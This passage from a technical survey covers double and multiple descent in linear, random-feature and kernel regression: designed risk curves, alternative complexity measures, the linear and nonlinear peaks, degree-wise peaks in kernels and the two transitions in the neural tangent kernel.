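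ρ² ≤ σ²E[cᵀGc]/(E‖c‖² + 1).

For unit-variance Gaussian features and large n and p, this condition becomes r² ≤ σ²γ/(γ − 1)², where r² = pρ² is the total signal variance. The signal variance can be at most twice the noise variance at γ = 2, and at most about an eighth of it at γ = 10. The condition applies only to the falls, but the same ρ must satisfy it at every fall on the list, so a curve that keeps falling and rising far past the threshold needs a weak signal.

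### How much the construction proves

The theorem shows that no general law limits the number of peaks past the threshold, even for linear regression with independent features. It is much weaker as a guide to real data.

The large rises come from training sets in which all n values of the new feature fall in the middle mode. This has probability 3⁻ⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ for n = 100, but such sets can still dominate the excess risk because it is an average over training sets. In almost every training set of that size, some values lie near ±μ and keep the weights from growing, so the risk changes little. A simulation would therefore not show the rises near their theoretical height.

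A second limitation is that the true model changes, an objection Bach also raised against the isotropic curve. The zero-signal version avoids this problem because its outcomes are the same noise throughout, but it has no signal to learn.

The curve also depends on the order of the features. Chen and colleagues point out that the same data points give different curves if the features arrive in a different order. The effect does not need mixtures. Suppose 100 samples have 200 features with variance 1 and 200 with variance 0.001, with σ² = 1 and no signal. The formula of Wu and Xu gives these curves:

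- If the strong features come first, the excess risk diverges at p = 100, falls to 1.0 at p = 200 and ends at 0.99 with all 400 features.
- If the weak features come first, the curve is the same up to p = 200. It then climbs to about 11 at p = 300, where the data contain as many strong features as samples, and ends at the same 0.99.

A parameter-wise curve therefore depends on the order in which features are added as well as on the data set. Only the second of the two orders here produces an extra peak, and few analysts would choose it because it adds the least variable features first.

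Chen and colleagues themselves remark that complex curves rarely appear in practice outside carefully curated constructions. They conclude that realistic curves come from a poorly understood interaction between typical data and the preferences built into the fitting method. They kept this remark in the version published at NeurIPS in 2021.

*Double and Single Descent in Causal Inference* (2023) gives one reason to expect smoother risk curves. It shows that an interpolating linear regression can be read as an average of smaller models, and averaging tends to reduce variance. But concluding that this improves predictions requires further assumptions, and the risk curves designed to rise show why some assumption is necessary.

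### What should the horizontal axis measure?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that some second descents appear because the method of adding parameters changes partway along the parameter-count axis.

Curth and colleagues' clearest case is a decision tree, which splits the data into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each. In an experiment by Belkin and colleagues, the parameter count grows first by adding leaves to one tree and then, once the tree can grow no further, by averaging more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately. For a fixed number of trees, the error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves, and for a fixed number of leaves it only fell as trees were added. The double descent came from joining the two curves, and switching from leaves to trees earlier moved the peak or removed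 it.

For linear regression the switch is hidden. Curth and colleagues prove that, past the threshold, the ridgeless fit makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n derived features, the directions vⱼ along which the training samples vary. The fit therefore always estimates n coefficients, and extra raw features only change the directions. This suggests that the number k of directions the fit keeps and the number of raw features beyond k can be varied separately.

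They tested this on the random-feature experiment with 10,000 handwritten digits. The error was U-shaped in k and fell steadily as raw features were added at fixed k. Switching between increasing k and adding raw features at a chosen point moved the peak, and switching several times produced several peaks, some past p = n. A second descent can therefore occur in models that never fit the training data exactly.

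This account does not explain the curves of Chen and colleagues. Past the threshold, their fit always keeps all n directions and only the number of extra features grows, yet the risk still rises and falls as designed. Curth and colleagues saw steady improvement as the number of extra features grew, but that result depends on their data and can fail on other data.

Curth and colleagues also propose replacing the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters, equal to n times the average of ‖c‖² over the test cases. Below the threshold, the same formula applied to the training cases gives exactly p. In their experiments on trees, boosting (which adds small trees in sequence) and linear regression, each double descent curve became U-shaped when they plotted test error against the new measure. They did not study neural networks.

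Two later papers examine this choice of axis. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) measure a model's complexity by the gap between its test error and training error. An ordinary least-squares fit with d features has an expected gap of σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)), and they assign to any other model the d that gives the same gap. One version of the measure uses the real outcomes and includes bias, while the other, called intrinsic, uses a model fitted to pure noise. For the ridgeless estimator, the intrinsic count rises until p = n and then falls.

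Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, point out that Curth and colleagues' measure equals the variance part of the risk multiplied by n/σ². It does not depend on the signal, so it misses the bias. They instead use the norm of the estimated coefficients, which they do not claim is the best measure, and find that double descent disappears. Past the threshold, the risk increases with the norm, almost linearly when the penalty is small.

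The isotropic example with n = 100 and σ² = r² = 1 shows how the measures differ. The values below are large-sample limits.

| p | Effective parameters (Curth and colleagues) | Intrinsic count (Patil and colleagues) | Squared norm of coefficients | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 900 | 90 | 10.0 | 9.00 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 91 | 10.9 | 10.09 |
| 200 | 100 | 59 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
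| 1000 | 11 | 41 | 0.21 | 1.01 |

The models with 50 and 200 features have the same effective number of parameters but different risks, because the larger model has a bias of 0.5. Models with the same norm can also have different risks. In their experiments on random features, Wang and colleagues found that an overparameterised model has a lower risk than an underparameterised one with the same norm. In the isotropic example, the overparameterised model has the higher risk. At a squared norm of 2, the excess risk is 1.00 with 50 features and 1.83 with about 171.

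The designed curves show a further difference between these measures. With zero signal, the excess risk is σ²/n times the effective number of parameters of Curth and colleagues, so every designed curve becomes a straight line when plotted against that number, but only because both axes then show the same quantity. Each new feature past the threshold adds a positive term to XXᵀ, so with zero signal the expected squared norm of the coefficients, σ² times the trace of G, falls at every step whatever the feature's distribution. A curve designed to have ten peaks past the threshold therefore still has all ten when plotted against the norm, in reverse order.

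## Why do random-feature models have two kinds of peak?

In linear regression, each parameter belongs to one input feature, so a larger model also has more information about each case. The random-feature model separates the number of parameters from the number of inputs. It takes an input x with d entries and computes p features

zᵢ = φ(θᵢ·x/√d), for i = 1 to p.

Each θᵢ is a vector of d random weights that stays fixed during training. The function φ is the activation, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or tanh, an S-shaped curve. Ridge regression fits the p coefficients a of a weighted sum of the features, so the model is a two-layer neural network that trains only its output layer. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived an exact formula for its risk in the limit where n, p and d grow in proportion.

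The risk of a random-feature model can peak in two places because it depends on three numbers instead of two: the number of training samples n, the input dimension d and the number of features p. D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, studied a linear target y = β·x/√d + ε with independent standard normal inputs. They found that the risk can peak at n = d, which they call the linear peak, and again at n = p, which they call the nonlinear peak. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ².

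### The activation as a straight line plus noise

For a standard normal z, the straight line that best approximates φ(z) has slope E[φ′(z)], and what remains is uncorrelated with z. Let

η = E[φ(z)²], ζ = (E[φ′(z)])², r = ζ/η.

The degree of linearity r lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the activation's mean square that comes from the straight line. Stack the n training inputs into a matrix X and the random weights into Θ. According to a result called Gaussian equivalence, the risk in the proportional limit stays the same if we replace the feature matrix Z by

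√ζ XΘᵀ/√d + √(η − ζ) W,

where W has independent standard normal entries. The curved part of the activation therefore acts as pure noise in the features.

This happens because different features are only weakly correlated. The overlap θᵢ·θⱼ/d between two random weight vectors is typically about 1/√d. The correlation between the linear parts of two features is also of that size, while the correlation between their curved parts is about 1/d or less. When the number of features is proportional to d, only the correlations of size 1/√d have a combined effect that persists as d grows. The features then have covariance ζΘΘᵀ/d + (η − ζ)I, the form that *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) gives for activations with mean zero.

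For ReLU, η = 1/2 and ζ = 1/4, so r = 0.5, the value that d'Ascoli and colleagues report. This η includes the square of ReLU's average value, a constant that adds no noise. Excluding it gives η ≈ 0.34 and r ≈ 0.73, which is the better guide to the risk. For tanh, η ≈ 0.394 and ζ ≈ 0.367, so r ≈ 0.93 (d'Ascoli and colleagues give about 0.92). Smaller inputs raise this value because they stay in the nearly straight middle of the tanh curve. The absolute value has r = 0 because its slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero, and a linear activation has r = 1.

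Gaussian equivalence depends on n, p and d growing in proportion. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that it can fail when the model grows quadratically with d. With far more features than samples, *Random features and polynomial rules* (2024) finds a peak or a descent each time n becomes comparable to a power of d.

### Why the eigenvalues reach zero only at n = p

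The linear part of the feature matrix passes through the n × d matrix X, so its rank is at most the smallest of n, p and d. The noise part has rank min(n, p). When p is larger than d, the rank of the linear part stops growing with n at n = d, where X is square and some of its singular values are close to zero. The rank of the noise part keeps growing until n = p.

The full matrix has the higher of the two ranks, so its smallest non-zero eigenvalues approach zero only at n = p, where the ridgeless risk diverges. At n = d the noise part fills in the directions where the linear part is weak, which keeps the eigenvalues away from zero. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue has no local minimum there. They say the nonlinearity implicitly regularises the linear peak.

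Random-feature models have the same structure as the two-scale example from linear regression. The feature covariance has d strong directions, which come from the linear part, and p − d weak directions with variance η − ζ. For tanh and p = 10d, the strong directions have an average variance of about 3.7 and the weak ones 0.027. The linear peak is the finite peak at the gap between the strong and weak variances, and the nonlinear peak is the divergence at n = p.

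Very wide models make the damping explicit. As p grows with n and d fixed, the inner products between samples, divided by p, approach ζXXᵀ/d + (η − ζ)I. The ridgeless random-feature model then makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty

λ = (d/n)(1 − r)/r.

A linear activation gives no penalty and an infinite peak at n = d. A more curved activation gives a larger penalty and a lower peak. The table shows the excess risk in this limit for a signal variance of 1, using a formula from *Multiple Descent in the Multiple Random Feature Model* (Meng, Yao and Cao, 2024), which also covers infinitely wide models.

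| n/d | Linear, SNR 0.2 | tanh, SNR 0.2 | ReLU, SNR 0.2 | tanh, SNR 2 | ReLU, SNR 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 1 | infinite | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.2, tanh gives a clear peak at n = d and ReLU gives a low hump. Neither activation gives a noticeable peak at an SNR of 2. At the lower SNR, none of these ridgeless models does better than predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1, even with five samples per input dimension.

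Near r = 1, where d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the curves as changing abruptly, the linear peak changes steeply but continuously in the wide limit. At a ratio of 0.2, the excess risk at n = d is 7 for r = 0.93, about 23 for r = 0.99 and about 77 for r = 0.999. The nonlinear peak does jump when there is no penalty, because it is infinite for every r below 1 and absent at r = 1, where the noise part vanishes.

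### The phase diagrams

D'Ascoli and colleagues mapped the test loss of tanh features against p/d and n/d, using a penalty of λ = 0.1p/d. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the map has one line of high loss, along n = p. Increasing either n or p while holding the other fixed crosses this line once, so the loss has one peak in each case.

At a ratio of 0.2, a second ridge appears along n = d. A sample-wise curve with p above d crosses both ridges and has two peaks. A parameter-wise curve holds n fixed and moves parallel to the line n = d, so it crosses only n = p. This two-peaked pattern, called triple descent, is therefore a sample-wise effect. In most cases the loss does not fall before the first peak, so the curve has only two descents despite the name.

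The appendix varies r directly at the same penalty. With p = 10d, the linear peak is visible only when the noise is stronger than the signal and r is above about 0.8. With n = 10d, the parameter-wise curve has a peak at every r except r = 1, where it only falls. Linear features span at most d directions, however many features there are, so they cannot span the n directions needed to fit all the samples.

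As the activation becomes more linear, the peak at n = p shrinks and the peak at n = d grows, and for a range of activations both are present. In simulations with d = 100, p = 1,000 and a ratio of 0.2, the peak at n = d is strongest for the linear activation, weaker for tanh and ReLU, and absent for the absolute value. The peak at n = p strengthens in the same order. The same paper reports a similar pattern in small trained networks.

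### Label noise and random weights

Under Gaussian equivalence, the excess risk of a fitted model with coefficients a is

‖√ζ Θᵀa − β‖²/d + (η − ζ)‖a‖².

The two peaks come from different terms of the same formula. The first term compares the model's linear part, √ζ Θᵀa, with the true coefficients. The second is the noise that the curved part adds to a prediction. The norm of a peaks at n = p, where the features have tiny eigenvalues, but not at n = d unless r = 1. At n = d the norm of Θᵀa peaks instead, which means the model's linear part has fitted too much noise.

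The two peaks also come from different sources of randomness. For ReLU features with p = 100d and a small penalty, D'Ascoli and colleagues split the loss into a bias and three variances, which come from the label noise, the random weights Θ and the sampled inputs. The label noise and the random weights both contribute to the nonlinear peak at n = p, and the random weights still produce a peak there when the labels are clean. At n = d, only the label-noise variance peaks, so the linear peak disappears from the loss without label noise.

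A peak can occur without label noise because the random features cannot express the linear target exactly, and the part they miss acts like label noise. With tanh features and p = 10d, this part is only about 0.8% of the signal variance, but the tiny eigenvalues at n = p amplify it without limit as the penalty falls to zero.

Other authors report that the bias diverges at n = p too, because they define bias differently. Adlam and Pennington (2020) show in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that this older definition includes some variance terms, since it averages over the label noise but holds the random weights and training inputs fixed. Their finer decomposition moves those terms to the variance.

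### Was the cause of the linear peak proved?

In their abstract, d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the linear peak "solely" to overfitting the noise in the labels. They support this with the plotted decomposition and earlier work on linear networks. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2020), the first reviewer asked whether the claim had a precise mathematical statement and a proof, and was disappointed that their reply did not clarify this. The meta-review asked for a proof or extensive experiments, and quoted the reviewer's observation that the total variance, unlike the loss, seemed able to peak near n = d even with clean labels. The published paper contains no theorem on the point.

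In the wide limit the claim about the loss can be proved. With clean labels and a signal variance of 1, the excess risk of the equivalent ridge regression is

κ²/[(1 + κ)² − d/n],

where κ is the effective penalty and solves κ = λ + (d/n)κ/(1 + κ). Substituting u = 1/κ turns the risk into 1/[(1 + u)² − u²d/n]. As n grows, d/n falls and u rises. A smaller d/n makes the denominator larger. So does a larger u, provided that d/n is below 1 + κ, and the equation for κ guarantees this. The risk therefore falls at every step, with no peak at n = d. Label noise adds a separate term, and only that term can produce the linear peak.

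The reviewer was also partly right, because with clean labels the total variance rises and then falls as n grows. Nakkiran's split counts the randomness of the inputs as variance. For a linear activation with n below d, it gives a squared bias of (1 − n/d)² and a variance of (n/d)(1 − n/d), which peaks at n = d/2. The variance of wide tanh models peaks at about the same place. The loss still falls because the squared bias drops faster than the variance rises. For models of moderate width, where the random weights also matter, the evidence is still the plotted decomposition.

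### Ridge, ensembling and training time

D'Ascoli and colleagues report that ridge and ensembling suppress the nonlinear peak but barely affect the linear one. For ensembling, they averaged the predictions of 10 models with independent random weights. Averaging removes much of the variance due to the weights, and this variance contributes to the nonlinear peak at n = p. At the linear peak, where n = d, each model with p = 100d is close to the wide limit, in which the prediction no longer depends on the particular weights. All 10 models also fit the same noisy labels, so averaging cannot remove the error caused by label noise.

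The ridge result depends on the penalties they tried. With ReLU features and p = 100d, they raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 (their own parameter is λd/p). At n = p, the relevant eigenvalues come from the weak directions, whose variance is about 0.09, so λ = 0.1 is large enough to flatten the peak. At n = d, the nonlinear part already acts as a penalty about 90 times as large as the one they added, so raising λ has almost no effect on the peak.

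A larger penalty lowers the linear peak. With wide tanh features and a ratio of 0.2, the penalty used for the phase diagrams lowers the excess risk at n = d from 7.0 to about 2.6. The best penalty for isotropic features, which Hastie and colleagues derived, would lower it to 0.85, below the risk of predicting zero. That penalty is about 67 times the one tanh supplies and 14 times the one ReLU supplies. One reviewer objected that the paper tested a single fixed penalty and suggested choosing the best one for every combination of n, p and d.

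The same reasoning gives the best activation for a very wide model without an explicit penalty. The implicit penalty is optimal when (1 − r)/r = σ², so r should be 1/(1 + σ²). At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, this gives r = 2/3, close to ReLU's 0.73. With clean labels, the best activation is linear. *Optimal Activation Functions for the Random Features Regression Model* (Wang, 2022) optimises the activation at finite width. Without an explicit penalty, a linear activation often gives the lowest test error for small models and a nonlinear one for large models. A linear activation can also remove double descent.

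Gradient descent fits directions with large eigenvalues first, so the linear peak, which depends on larger eigenvalues, appears earlier in training than the nonlinear peak, which depends on eigenvalues close to zero. D'Ascoli and colleagues showed this order in trained networks instead of random-feature models, because their random-feature results used the final ridge solution.

In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) computed the test error of random-feature models at every time under gradient flow. The peak at the interpolation threshold develops only after a definite time, and the error there first passes through a minimum, so stopping early helps for some settings. Triple descent develops in a similar way. When p is far above n, the error can fall in two stages separated by a long plateau, and for other settings it shows a wide bump over time. The derivation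 assumes Gaussian equivalence and, like their solution for linear regression, is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree closely with the resulting curves.

### Several kinds of feature in one model

With a single activation, the parameter-wise curve has one peak. Meng and colleagues found more peaks in models with two or more activations. Their double random-feature model has p₁ features with activation φ₁ and p₂ features with activation φ₂. Ridge regression fits all p = p₁ + p₂ coefficients together, and the target is again linear.

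If the activations have the same scale, the model behaves like an ordinary random-feature model and the risk peaks at p = n. If the second activation is almost zero, its features contribute almost nothing and the risk peaks at p₁ = n, or equivalently p = n(1 + p₂/p₁). Between these extremes, both peaks can appear, for the same reason as in the two-scale linear example.

Meng and colleagues derived the exact limit of the excess risk and used it to prove that both peaks exist. As λ approaches zero, the risk diverges at p = n. As the scale of φ₂ then shrinks, the risk grows without limit at p₁ = n but stays bounded at any fixed point between the peaks. The risk also has a finite limit as p grows, so it descends again after the second peak.

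The proof does not give the scale at which the second peak appears, and the authors say a formal condition is hard to find. They estimated the scale roughly using simulations with n = 1,000 samples, d = 300, equal numbers of the two kinds of feature, and a noise standard deviation one tenth of the signal's. The two activations were ELU(3x) (a smoothed relative of ReLU) and ReLU(x/c).

- With c = 1, the risk peaked only at p = n.
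- With c = 3 and c = 4, it peaked at both p = n and p = 2n.
- With c = 40, the peak at p = 2n was large and the one at p = n very small.

At c = 4, the large features were about ten times the size of the small ones, a variance ratio of about 100. The extra peak in the two-scale linear example appeared at a similar ratio, between 50 and 100.

Changing the ratio of the two feature counts moves the second peak as predicted. For p₁/p₂ equal to 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2, it appeared near p/n = 3, 2.25, 1.83 and 1.5. A smaller penalty is enough to remove the peak at p = n. At λ = 0.03 the risk only fell as p increased. As λ decreased, the peak at p = 2n appeared first, and the peak at p = n followed at λ = 0.0003. The tiny eigenvalues at p = n belong to the small-scale features, so even a very small penalty can outweigh them.

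The better side of the peaks depends on the noise level. Risk was lowest far past both peaks when the signal was strong relative to the noise, but when the signal was weak, the best model had fewer features than samples.

By the same reasoning, a model with more activations should have one peak for each. Three ReLU activations with scales 9, 1 and 0.1, and feature counts in the ratio 1:1:3, should give peaks at p/n = 1, 2.5 and 5. Four activations with scales 80, 9, 1 and 0.1, and feature counts in the ratio 1:1:1:3, should give peaks at 1, 2, 3 and 6. The simulated curves match in both cases. The exact risk formula covers any number K of activations, but the proof of extra peaks covers only two. For larger K, the evidence for K peaks is the formula's plotted curves and these simulations.

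The data distribution stays the same along the curve, so this is a cleaner example of multiple descent than the constructions of Chen and colleagues, where each new feature changes the true model. The peaks still depend on deliberate design, because the features must differ in scale by a large factor. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* therefore groups this work with results that use the architecture to place the peaks.

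### How exact the formulas are near the peaks

Most recent work approximates the random test error with a deterministic formula and bounds the difference. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) does this for a "student" random-feature model trained on the predictions of another, the "teacher". Its formulas depend on the eigenvalues of the feature map and do not require n, p and d to grow in fixed proportion. For the teacher, the bound is relative to the test error, so the formula stays accurate even when that error is very small.

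*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarizes the teacher's error with a single number ν. The model with p random features has the same error as ridge regression on the full feature space with penalty ν. Limited width therefore acts as an additional penalty, as limited data does in linear regression. The paper proves its theorems for the deterministic formula and uses simulations and partial theory to connect that formula to actual random models.

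These guarantees are weakest close to the nonlinear peak. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) bounds the distance between the average fitted coefficients and their formula by a constant times 1/(λ⁴√n). This bound shrinks only if λ falls more slowly than n^(−1/8). Even at n = 1,000,000, n^(−1/8) is about 0.18, far above the penalties at which the peak at n = p is tall. Meng and colleagues avoid the problem by letting n grow first and λ fall to zero afterwards, so their theorem describes ridgeless regression only as a limit. They list λ = 0 itself as future work.

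## Where do the peaks fall when model and data grow at different rates?

The linear and nonlinear peaks of the random-feature model appear when n, p and d grow in fixed proportion. In that regime a fit can learn only the linear part of the target. Many data sets have far more samples than input variables, and as n grows relative to d, a fit can also learn products of two variables, then products of three. Each degree adds a much larger group of directions than the last, and the risk can peak each time n passes the size of a group.

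### How a kernel sorts functions by degree

Kernel regression predicts the outcome of a new case from its similarity to the training cases, as measured by a function called the kernel. An inner-product kernel depends only on x·x′/d, where x and x′ are two inputs with d entries each. Kernel regression gives the same predictions as ridge regression on a long, often infinite, list of features. For the kernel (x·x′/d)², the features are the products of all pairs of entries of x, divided by d.

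With d = 100 inputs there are 100 linear functions, 5,050 products of two entries (squares included) and 171,700 products of three. In general, degree k adds a group of N_k ≈ d^k/k! new directions.

If the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, then by symmetry all feature directions of the same degree have the same variance. For a smooth kernel, the total variance w_k of degree k hardly depends on the input dimension d. This total is split equally among the N_k directions of that degree, so each has variance h = w_k/N_k. If w_1 and w_2 are similar and d = 100, a degree-2 direction has about 1/50 the variance of a linear one.

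The effective penalty κ determines which groups the fit recovers. The exponential kernel, exp(x·x′/d), has w_k close to 1/k!. With d = 100 and no ridge penalty, the equation for κ gives these average recovered fractions of each coefficient:

| n | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 88% | 7% |

As d grows, the steps become sharp. When n is between d^k and d^(k+1), and far from both, the fit recovers the best degree-k approximation of the target and nothing of higher degree. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, worked out the remaining case, the steps themselves, where n is proportional to N_k.

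### A bound with several valleys

The first theoretical sign of several peaks in kernel regression was an upper bound on the risk. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, studied the ridgeless kernel fit to noisy data. For n between d^k and d^(k+1), they proved that the variance is at most

C(d^k/n + n/d^(k+1)),

where C does not depend on n or d. The two terms match the noise on the two sides of the isotropic risk curve: d^k/n comes from the directions that the data resolve, and n/d^(k+1) from those that they do not.

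The bound is smallest at n = d^(k+1/2). For d = 100, the first two valleys are at n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, where the bound is 0.2C. Between them, at n = 10,000, it is about C. The bound therefore rises and falls as n grows. Under a smoothness condition on the target, the bias has a bound of the same shape.

Liang and colleagues' upper bound proves that a kernel fit passing through every noisy label can still have a vanishing risk at most growth rates of n. Peaks in the bound do not prove that the risk has peaks, because the risk could lie well below the bound. At n = d^k the bound is only an unspecified constant. It also leaves out the factor k!, and including that factor moves the second peak from 10,000 samples to about 5,000 when d = 100. Liang and colleagues simulated the variance at n = 5,000 for many values of d and found peaks where they expected them, but they left a matching lower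 bound as an open problem.

They also proved that the second term disappears if the kernel is a polynomial of degree k. Such a kernel has no higher-degree directions, so once n is well past d^k, the bound keeps falling as n grows.

### Exact curves and the height of the peaks

Exact results for the steps came in 2022. Misiakiewicz derived them for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere or over the corners of a hypercube. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Misiakiewicz, Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) covered the sphere and extended the result to some convolutional kernels.

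The difficulty is that the degree-k features are not independent. With d = 100, about 5,000 degree-2 features are all functions of the same 100 numbers. Both papers prove that the eigenvalues of the degree-k feature matrix nevertheless follow the same limiting distribution as those of a matrix with independent entries. This works because each feature depends, at least approximately, on only a few of the inputs. When n is proportional to N_k, the problem then splits into three parts:

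- The fit recovers every component of degree below k, because n is far larger than those groups.
- Degree k behaves like isotropic linear regression with N_k parameters, so its noise part peaks at n = N_k.
- Higher degrees act as a ridge penalty through the kernel and as label noise through the target.

The strength of that penalty relative to the degree-k features is

ζ = (w_(k+1) + w_(k+2) + … + nλ)/w_k.

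The effective noise τ² is the label noise plus the variance of the target's components above degree k. At n = N_k, the noise part of the excess risk is 0.17τ² for ζ = 1 and 1.1τ² for ζ = 0.1. For small ζ it is close to τ²/(2√ζ), as in the two-scale linear example.

The gap between the variances of single directions is therefore a poor guide to the height of a peak. In high dimension that gap is always wide, but the weak directions are so numerous that their total variance can still act as a strong ridge penalty. For the exponential kernel, ζ is 0.72, 0.44 and 0.31 at the first three steps, and the noise part of the error is only 0.24τ², 0.38τ² and 0.50τ². The fit also learns the degree-k part of the target as it passes step k, which lowers the error, so such a kernel shows a peak only if the noise is large. A ridge penalty with nλ = w_k raises ζ to at least 1 and nearly removes the peak at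 that step.

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of the weights using kernels in which w_k falls by a constant factor, the spectral gap, from each degree to the next. The target had variance 1/k² in each degree k up to 7, and there was no label noise or ridge penalty. The table applies the same weights and target to d = 100. It uses Wu and Xu's formula, which applies here because Misiakiewicz proved that the kernel fit has the same limiting risk as ridge regression on independent Gaussian features with the same variances.

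| n | Excess risk, gap 8 | Excess risk, gap 32 | Excess risk, gap 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.79 | 3.19 |
| 1,500 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 5,150 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 176,750 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

With a gap of 128, the fit has a higher risk than predicting zero (1.51) at 100 samples and again at 5,150, even though the labels are clean. With a gap of 8, the steps are still visible, but the rises between them are about 2 or 3%. In their own experiment with convolutional kernels on smaller inputs, Xiao and colleagues found several peaks for gaps of 32 and 128, and curves that never rose for gaps of 2 and 8.

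The peak sample sizes in the table are sums over all degrees up to k. The 100 linear directions use up 100 samples, so the second group's peak comes at about 5,150 instead of 5,050. This correction matters more for small d. In simulations with d = 24 and up to 24,000 samples, the risk curve followed the corrected formula closely, even though the theorem describes the limit of large d. The theorem also assumes that the target's coefficients from degree k upwards are random, but the simulations matched the formula for individual targets. Misiakiewicz describes the step that a proof for fixed targets would need.

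The architecture can move the peaks. A one-layer convolutional kernel compares two inputs patch by patch, so none of its features multiply entries from different patches. With six patches of 20 entries, its first two groups have 120 and about 1,250 directions. An ordinary inner-product kernel on the same 120 entries has groups of 120 and about 7,260 directions, so its second peak occurs at almost six times as many samples.

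The same formula gives the table's peaks and those of linear regression. Mel and Ganguli (2021) derived it independently in *A Theory of High Dimensional Regression with Arbitrary Correlations*, for ridge regression with any covariance and any target, with n and p in fixed proportion. Like Bodin and Macris, they found that well-separated scales add sample-wise peaks. They also found that the factor 1/(1 − A) is the rate at which the effective penalty κ rises with the ridge penalty λ. At a peak, a tiny change in λ therefore has an unusually large effect on the fit.

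One of their examples closely resembles the first two degrees of a kernel, with 100 times as many weak directions as strong ones. At λ = 0, κ changes very steeply with λ when n equals the number of strong directions, p/101, and again when n = p.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Real inputs are rarely isotropic. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, August 2026) extends the theory to Gaussian inputs whose j-th largest variance is proportional to j^(−a). Isotropic inputs have a = 0, and larger values of a concentrate the variance in fewer directions. The kernels and targets are polynomials of fixed degree.

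For a below 1, the variance of the fit still peaks when n is of order d, d² and so on, but the peaks shrink as a grows. Directions of the same degree no longer have the same variance, so the fit resolves them gradually as n increases instead of all at once. As a approaches 1, the peaks disappear and the valleys between them fill in.

The bias can fall before the variance peaks. If the target depends mainly on the strongest input directions, the fit learns its degree-k part once n is of order d^(k(1−a)), while the variance peaks at n of order d^k. With d = 100 and a = 0.5, the strongest input direction has about 5.4% of the total variance instead of 1%, and the strongest degree-2 feature has about 29 times the variance it would have with isotropic inputs. A target along this feature therefore takes far fewer samples to learn. Most other degree-2 directions remain weak, and the fit resolves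 them only when n is of order d². The variance peaks there without a matching drop in bias.

This early learning requires strong alignment. Rizzi and colleagues consider targets whose coefficients fall as a power of the rank of the input directions, and the bias drops early only if that power is above 1/2. For a target that depends on one random direction of the input, the power is a/2, which is below 1/2 for every a below 1. The degree-k part of such a target is still learned only at n of order d^k. Their results for these single-direction targets assume a conjecture about the kernel's eigenfunctions, which they checked numerically.

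For a above 1, the inputs have a finite effective dimension however large d is. The variance of the ridgeless fit then stays constant as n grows, at a level proportional to σ²(a − 1), with no peaks. If the penalty added to XᵀX is constant, the variance falls roughly as n^(−1+1/a). The groups that produce the peaks therefore need inputs whose effective dimension is also high.

### Two transitions in the tangent kernel

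The kernels so far have an infinite number of features, and only n varies. A neural network of finite width has a second quantity that can grow at its own rate. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, studied a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(θⱼ·x/√d).

A network with one hidden layer of m units has d weights θⱼ and one output weight aⱼ per unit, so p = m(d + 1). If the network is very wide, its weights barely move during training, and its output changes almost linearly with them. Gradient descent then has the same effect as regression with the neural tangent kernel, whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the starting weights.

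The neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network with m hidden units is the sum of two parts. The second-layer part has m features, φ(θⱼ·x/√d)/√m, the same features as an ordinary random-feature model. The first-layer part has md features, one for each entry of each θⱼ. On n training samples, the first-layer part has rank at most min(md, n), and the second-layer part has rank at most min(m, n). The two parts can therefore reach full rank at very different widths.

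A network with 100 inputs and 5 hidden units has 505 parameters, too few to fit 1,000 samples exactly, and its first-layer part has rank at most 500. With 10 units, the network has 1,010 parameters and the first-layer part can reach rank 1,000. This is the ordinary interpolation threshold, where p is about n. The second-layer part still has rank at most 10. It can reach rank 1,000 only with 1,000 units, when the network has 101,000 parameters, about 100 times the number of samples.

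In general, the second transition is at p = n(d + 1). If d grows in proportion to n, this value of p is of order n², which is why Adlam and Pennington call it the quadratic scale. In the example, it is about a tenth of n².

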